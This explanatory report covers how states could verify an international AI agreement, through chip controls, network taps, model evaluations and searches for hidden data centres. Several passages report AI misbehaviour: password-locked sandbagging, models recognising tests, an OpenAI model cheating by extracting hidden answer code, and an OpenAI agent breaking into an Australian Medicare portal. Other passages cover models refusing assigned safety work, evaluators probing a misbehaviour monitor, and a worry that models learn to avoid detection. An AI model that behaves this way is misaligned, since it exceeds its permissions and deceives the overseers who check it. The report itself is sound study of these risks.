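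At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take almost four and a half hours, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. The same link could carry more than 600,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, based on Cankaya and colleagues' estimate that a typical chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token.

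A group could still train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 226 days to reach 10^24, so a strict agreement would need smaller groups or additional checks. Developers are also learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which would weaken the limit over time.

Scher and Thiergart think states could introduce bandwidth limits with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. The limits suit a data centre that only serves customers, but B couldn't apply them to the chips it uses for its permitted training run.

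### Controls built into the chip

On-chip mechanisms could give a verifier a more exact record than equipment outside the chip. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with system software that an authorised party hasn't approved. With secure attestation, the chip uses a private key to sign a statement of which code and data it processed. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version of these signed statements already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have introduced or announced confidential computing, a related feature that processes data without exposing it to the computer's owner. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it for testing models privately.

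A and B can't assume that these features would withstand an attack by a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own security technologies and AMD's. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

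Offline licensing would limit how much a chip can compute. The chip would need a signed licence for a certain amount of work, count down as it calculated, and stop when the allowance ran out. It could receive the licence without an internet connection. In a design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would enforce the limit. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100.

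Whoever issues the licences could shut down B's chips by refusing renewal, which is the power China feared in the H20 dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which B issues its own licences and A can see each one but not block it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, recommends working on licensing now, alongside more ambitious controls.

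The most ambitious of these is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything entering or leaving the chip. This guarantee processor could confirm that a run had stayed below a compute cap without revealing exactly how much compute it used. It could also enforce rules, and a group of states could share the power to change them. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

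FlexHEGs don't fit neatly into either the on-chip or the off-chip category. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips and changes to existing ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

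### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are ready now. Counting operations on the chip still requires research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. On that estimate, a programme that began in January 2027 would cover enough chips between mid-2032 and early 2035.

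| Mechanism | State of development | Main cost | What the states must trust | Use with existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure attestation | On sale, but probably not secure against a state | Stronger chips, perhaps replacing old ones | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Only chips that have the feature |
| Offline licensing | Design | Years of development | The chip and whoever issues licences | Limited |
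| FlexHEG | Design | Development, and an enclosure for each chip or server | A jointly checked device and its supply chain | Possible for some versions |
| Network taps | Detailed design for outside connections, less complete between chips | Taps, storage and a trusted data centre | Their own equipment and the guards | Yes, but the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power measurement | Laboratory tests | Up to one sensor per chip | The sensors and the recordings of permitted work | Yes |
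| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing technology | Loss of large-scale training | Inspection of every connection | Yes |

Off-chip equipment is the better choice for an agreement in the next few years because states can add it to the chips they already own. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their tap would cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Equipping every data centre would be a much larger job. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for each chip, which means millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

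Engineers have built several of the parts, including taps for ordinary networks, chips with security features, and Kimpson's current monitor. Researchers have also recomputed segments of training in experiments. The gateway for outside connections, the mutually verified data centre and the flexHEG exist only as designs. No published test appears to have applied the whole procedure to a large training run, so estimates of its cost and reliability are still experts' guesses.

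### Using several kinds of evidence

Because any one of these methods may fail, Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the states' own intelligence work. Each layer should provide meaningful evidence of compliance even if the others fail.

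If three layers each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 94 percent chance of catching it. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, an error in the chip register could cause several layers to fail at once, since each would be applied to the wrong set of chips.

Methods that rely on people are useful mainly because they fail for different reasons than technical methods do. A technician may know about an unrecorded cable that no tap can detect. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, employees could privately read some of what their employer had declared and meet the verifiers regularly in person. States could start this before the technical equipment was ready. But it might catch little if only a few loyal people knew about the violation, and an authoritarian government could frighten potential whistleblowers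 into silence. Intelligence work doesn't need B's permission, but A may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else without exposing its sources.

### Switching the chips off

If A can't confirm what some chips are doing, B can turn them off and let A verify that they stay off. Scher and colleagues include this fallback in their draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically reliable, with the complete shutdown of a facility as the last resort. Gathering the chips in a few monitored buildings would make shutdown easier, because the operator could cut the power from one place. Inspectors would then check that no electricity reached the chips and that nobody removed them. Telling whether a chip is running is much easier than working out what it is computing, and it doesn't require access to code, data or customers' requests.

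Chips that are switched off can't do any useful work. At $30,000 each, B's 30,000 H100s would be about $900 million of idle hardware, and B would be unlikely to agree to switch off the ones its armed forces depended on. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measure is technically feasible, not whether a state would accept it.

B could also expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on. A would know at once, but its time to respond would depend on the rule's compute limit. The 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about one day to reach 10^24.

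## Checking the models themselves

Suppose the chip counts and the recomputed segments confirm that B trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the cap. A still doesn't know what the model can do. Nor does A know whether B trained it to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent, because that training takes so little computation that it would hardly change the total. B may also guard the model file so poorly that a criminal group can copy it. A can learn any of this only if someone examines the model itself and A believes the examiner's report.

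### What an examiner would look for

An examiner measures dangerous capabilities by giving the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and comparing the results with an agreed limit. Refusals can make the results misleading, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. When METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards.

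Safety training needs a different kind of test, because it affects what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The examiner gives the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by leaving a password within its reach, and records what it does.

Security matters because anyone who copies the file can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it on hardware outside the agreement. An examiner could check who has access to the file and try to break in. B could hardly give that job to A, since a list of weaknesses would show A how to steal the model. Even a neutral examiner adds some risk. METR's *Updates* (2026), a list of its announcements, includes two security incidents at METR that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

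The examiner must also confirm that B's customers use the model that passed. A hash of the file can confirm this if trustworthy hardware reports which file is running. But developers update their models often, and any change produces a new hash. The agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test, or B could pass with one version and deploy another a week later.

### How much the examiner can see

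Each kind of access answers some of these questions and leaves others open.

| Access | What the examiner can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model has a capability or fault that appears in the tests | Whether other questions or some retraining would bring out more |
| Internal records | How the developer tested the model and what went wrong when staff used it | Whether the records are complete |
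| Model weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Whether retraining reveals more capability, and whether the file matches the deployed one | What most of the numbers do |
| Staff | Shortcuts, disagreements and incidents that nobody wrote down | What employees don't know or are afraid to say |

Examiners have already worked with several of these combinations. For a review of Anthropic's risk assessment in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it could also read the model's chain of thought, the working text a reasoning model produces before its answer. That text can reveal a plan to cheat that does not appear in the answer.

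Access to staff is useful only if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

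### Testing a secret model with secret questions

B won't give A its model file, and A won't show B its test questions because B could train the model to pass them. Privacy-preserving evaluation tries to solve both problems by bringing the model and the questions together inside a secured computer.

A and B would first agree on a test program and read its code. B would then encrypt its model, A would encrypt its questions, and each would give the other a hash of its file so that neither could swap files later. The computer would decrypt both files in protected memory, check them against the hashes, run the model on the questions and score its answers. It would release only the agreed result, such as "below the limit", and erase everything else.

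Some chips already provide such memory through confidential computing, though it may not withstand an attack by a state. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these tests to be possible soon.

As with recomputation, neither state could trust a machine that the other had built. Harack and colleagues point out that a test's result depends on every layer of the system, from the building and network equipment to the chips, operating system and test program. They advise treating any system as vulnerable until it has survived years or decades of intense scrutiny, and they assume that a great power with unrestricted physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its controls. The test would therefore have to run in something like the mutually verified data centre, which doesn't exist yet.

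B also has reason to fear the questions. In an example from Harack and colleagues, A could include pictures of a camouflage pattern to find out whether B's military model recognises it. A would learn about a weakness in B's forces from what looked like a safety test. B therefore needs a way to check questions it isn't allowed to read. A then needs a way to check B's checking program, which might be designed to extract the questions, and each new check could require another without end.

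Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Experts from a neutral state might read more than either rival could. Several states could write their own secret tests for the same capability, and a test whose results differed sharply from the rest would need explaining. A could also commit to its questions with a cryptographic hash before B revealed its checking program. If the questions had a hidden purpose, A would have to risk discovery or refuse a check that other governments considered reasonable. But B could use each checking program only once, because A would prepare for it the next time.

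### Capabilities locked behind a password

A dishonest developer can train a model to perform badly unless the request contains a password. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues demonstrated this by training models to hide specific knowledge until they received a password. An examiner won't find the password by guessing, because there are about 3 × 10^21 possible passwords of 12 letters and digits, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 100 million years.

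Retraining a model often reveals capabilities that questioning alone misses. But according to Harack and colleagues, a capability might be hidden so well that no trace of it remains for retraining to strengthen. They conclude that an evaluation can establish only the minimum a model can do. Even when nobody has tried to hide capabilities, users often keep discovering new ones for months after a model's release.

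A could look for the lock in B's training algorithm, a check called algorithm verification. B would resist because the code may contain its most valuable discoveries. Automated tools could search the code for obvious tricks without showing it to a person, but Harack and colleagues doubt that this would be enough.

A less intrusive method is to measure how well the algorithm learns. A trusted computer would use B's secret code to train several small models on data that both sides know. Examiners could plot how the models' scores improve with compute and extend that curve to the size of B's full model. If the curve predicted a score of 80 percent and the full model scored 55, B would have to explain the gap. The cause might be innocent, such as poor data, and examiners could test for that by training a well-known algorithm on a random portion of B's data.

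Harack and colleagues also propose a register that lists only a hash of each algorithm, its owner's name and a public verdict from the national regulator that had read the code. If later tests exposed a lock, both the developer and the regulator would lose credibility. States could agree to publish registered algorithms after a few years, once competitors had caught up, and the hash would prove that B had published the algorithm it had registered.

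They also suggest a blunter defence against hidden capabilities, which is to cap the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could plausibly be a serious threat. States would again have to agree on a threshold.

None of this deals fully with systems made of several models. B could submit five modest models that are each harmless but become dangerous when combined. Harack and colleagues suggest requiring developers to declare how data and instructions pass between their models, but they don't know which tests would reliably detect such a combination.

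### What METR could conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a capability measurement can be even when the developer cooperates. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

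The result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. When METR counted them as failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR left them out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

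METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. A rival state would have to accept the developer's scores to reach the same conclusion.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

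METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR said that traditional pre-release tests could not rule this out, because examiners would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### When a model recognises a test

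A clean result also has a statistical limit. Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 scenarios in which a model could sabotage its user's work, and sees no sabotage. If the model sabotages a share p of all tasks, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The examiner can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million such tasks a day could sabotage 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption could fail if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways this could distort results. A model might hide a dangerous ability in a capability test, or appear more honest and cooperative than usual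 in a test of behaviour.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92.

The UK's AI Security Institute studied evaluation awareness alongside sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received safety work that it could quietly do badly. Another AI model played the user and simulated the computer system's responses.

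The researchers then searched the transcripts for any mention that the scenario might be a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 26.5 percent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read its chain of thought, so its zero is weak evidence. A lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

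To check for that, the researchers also showed each of the Anthropic models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from the institute's own everyday use of Anthropic's coding assistant, and asked which was the test. When the tests contained ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they contained opportunities for sabotage, all three models did much better. The institute had made the simulated computer system realistic, but the models could still recognize the test from the sensitive task. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, because sensitive tasks are the ones other states most want examiners to test.

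Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety work, which hindered the research but wasn't deceptive. The institute called its results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. It had tested only one kind of sabotage in a limited set of situations, and it could not rule out that a model would commit sabotage only when highly confident of going unnoticed. When the study appeared in April 2026, Anthropic had already published a risk report on the next version, Opus 4.6.

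In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the study by Harack and colleagues, added that accuracy falls as testing moves from one model to systems of several AI agents.

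### Evaluators inside the companies

Observing a model in use inside the company that built it partly avoids the problem of artificial tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

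Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, or basic design. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, still needs permission to publish.

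OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, but it did allow one employee each from METR and Redwood Research to spend three weeks trying to defeat its system for detecting misbehaving AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, announced by METR on 22 October, that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But banks can't choose their inspectors or send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR. It also chose Faculty, a company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and will pay for Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group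 with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's access may give the American public a much better account of the risks at Anthropic. It would do less to convince China, because an American company chose an American organisation as the evaluator and decided what the evaluator could see. The US government would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese evaluator working inside a Chinese company.

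### European regulators and certified states

In the European Union, a public authority decides who examines a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including models that foreign companies offer in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to provide source code or access to the model through an interface. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

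A developer could avoid these powers by keeping its most capable model off the European market, and they don't cover AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. For a civilian model sold in Europe, the Commission is a more credible examiner than an evaluator the developer chose. China might believe the Commission's findings about an American model more readily than METR's, although the EU is an American ally with its own commercial interests. The United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies and probably wouldn't let a European verdict settle a dispute with China. The Commission must also protect companies' secrets, so other governments might see only its conclusion.

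Trager and colleagues proposed a third approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an international organisation would certify states instead of companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a state had adequate rules for civilian AI and a regulator able to enforce them, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Member states would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified states and could stop exporting AI chips to them.

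Certification would be easier for states to accept, because foreign auditors would examine the national regulator's work and only the regulator would examine the secret models. But if a government wanted to hide a dangerous model, its regulator would probably help. The auditors could reduce that risk by repeating some of the regulator's tests, but they would then need the access to models that states are reluctant to give. The trade penalty would be weakest against the United States and China, because other members would find their chips, models and markets hardest to give up. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

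An agreement between A and B could combine parts of all three. The treaty body would appoint the examiners, and each state could reject a few of them. Examiners from both states and a neutral country would work inside the companies, and each could publish a dissent. They would also have to say whether any redactions had affected their conclusions, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four American companies. A would still have to trust that B had shown the examiners every model.

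### How long it took to tell Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The incident shows how much an affected state may depend on the developer for information. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

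Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
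| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company. A hotline between governments, like the one the United States and China agreed on in September, could not have shortened that part of the delay.

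OpenAI then waited another 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers. They wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Under a rule requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery, Australia would have learned of the breach at least 27 days earlier.

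Australia itself was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and its security chief hadn't told the AI Safety Institute about it when a minister's adviser asked on 19 September. An agreement would need each government to have a contact point that is always staffed and can recognise an AI incident.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. This had allowed it to report another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Australian officials learned of both breaches from OpenAI, the company that had caused them.

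## Finding facilities that were not declared

B can pass every check on its declared chips and models and still break the cap in a building A doesn't know about. If B declares a million H100s, the 29,000 undeclared ones it needs for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would add less than 3 percent to its stock, and 290 would be enough to break a cap of 10^24. Nuclear inspectors met the same problem in Iraq, which ran an undeclared programme while they checked its declared sites.

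Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Monitoring known chips then becomes more expensive, but inspectors can still check them one by one. Searching becomes much harder, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to rule out. But if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they only need to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

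### What each method observes

| Method | What it observes | Whose permission A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat, construction work | Nobody's |
| Signals intelligence | Network traffic and other communications | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The outside of buildings, in finer detail | B's, to enter its airspace |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | B's, unless A places them secretly |
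| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The power company's, and in practice B's |
| Sales, customs and ownership records | Who bought chips and other data centre equipment | The record holder's, though some are public |
| Interviews | What staff, builders and suppliers know | B's |
| Whistleblowers | What only insiders know | Nobody's, but an insider must take the risk |
| Visits to suspect sites | The inside of the building | B's |

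National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring other states without their cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. An AI agreement could include both promises. Hiding a large data centre would then be a violation whatever its chips were computing, so a state alleging a violation would have less to prove.

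Signals intelligence is of limited use here because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, and the data that enters or leaves is modest and intermittent. Ground sensors can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but they have to be close to the site, so A must already know where to look.

### How small a site a satellite can reveal

A satellite can photograph the equipment that cools the chips in a building, though not the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. It typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is unusual.

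A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by a type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Drones would give sharper pictures of the cooling equipment, but it would still look ordinary.

The experimental evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one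 analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The table combines their conclusions with the time each facility would need to complete a forbidden run at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Likely | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Likely in most cases | 290 days | 3 days |
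| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less likely | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Unlikely | 79 years | 290 days |

Satellites cannot recognise sites below a certain size. This limit is tolerable under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a single site that small would need years to exceed the cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require better detection, because a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

Concealment lowers the chance of finding a facility of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its facilities, a search can't rule out one with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They also say the effect of concealment is poorly studied, so nobody can put a reliable percentage on it. More efficient chips will also make a facility with a given computing capacity harder to find. If chips come to do twice as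 much calculation per watt, 10,000 H100-equivalents will need only 5 megawatts.

Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, says some are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it added that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. Epoch AI was also describing the United States, where permits and company documents are unusually easy to get.

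### Electricity records and false alarms

AI facilities draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company could therefore search its records for large, flat loads, but many innocent customers have them too. Pilz and Heim, whose estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated with 70 percent confidence that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. That range was probably too low, because it missed some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for themselves. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock as well.

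Suppose a search method flags 90 percent of hidden AI facilities but also 5 percent of ordinary data centres. Among 335 to 1,325 ordinary sites, it would raise between 17 and 66 false alarms. If only one hidden facility existed, each alarm would have a 1 to 5 percent chance of pointing to it. If an alarm counted only when a second, unrelated method with the same error rates flagged the same site, there would be between one and three false alarms, and that chance would rise to between 20 and 49 percent.

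The search becomes impractical for smaller sites. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so the same 5 percent error rate would produce 500 to 1,500 false alarms. Millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses draw similar amounts of power.

An agreement could reduce the number of suspect buildings by requiring states to declare every large data centre, including those without AI chips. The search could then concentrate on buildings that look like data centres but haven't been declared. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the sites that remain suspect. They would also have inspectors compare declared data centres with their building plans, to check for rooms the inspectors haven't seen.

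### Chips with a known owner and no known address

Searchers can also start by tracing who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Much of this tracing is easy because ownership is concentrated in a few large listed companies, which publish accounts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But this kind of tracing only estimates who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides chip makers' sales among their customers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them,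 and its total for China leaves out smuggled chips.

Far fewer chips have a known address. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of chips. The search has since improved. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent. The newer figures measure computing capacity, not the number of chips, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15 percent. They are also uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, so an American government worried about China would find the public map weakest there.

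Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound would be very loose, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. It also assumes that chips with known owners are where those owners say they are. A government that wanted to cheat could use chips belonging to a well-known company on its own territory.

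Comparing two sets of records can show inspectors where to look. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that bought Nvidia servers for Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the other 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. An inspector would want an explanation, though the discrepancy doesn't prove that the processors went to China. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking for undeclared data centres using the public statements and private documents of companies that supply other specialised equipment.

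### People who know about the site

A secret data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal its existence. Scher and colleagues propose that each government interview such people on its own territory, while international inspectors conduct fewer interviews as spot checks. States could also share what their spies had learned with the inspectors.

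Researchers dropping out of public view can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Some proposals for AI agreements similarly include tracking where leading researchers work.

Whistleblowers are especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn what happens inside a secret project. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably adopt an agreement like theirs only if people were already very worried about AI. Staff chosen for their loyalty are less likely to come forward.

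The number of insiders matters a great deal. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

With 20 insiders, the chance falls to 18 percent, so the people most likely to know about a small site are as hard to find as the site. The calculation also overstates the chance if the same fear keeps everyone silent.

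An agreement could make reporting safer by requiring members to protect whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution, letting whistleblowers contact the treaty body directly, and obliging other members to take in whistleblowers and their families. It could also offer rewards. If B controls its courts, a legal guarantee inside B may protect whistleblowers very little, so the offer of safety abroad would matter more. Inspectors would still have to check every report, since an insider can be mistaken and a rival can invent one. The most useful reports would include details inspectors could check, such as an address or chip serial numbers.

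### Combining the methods

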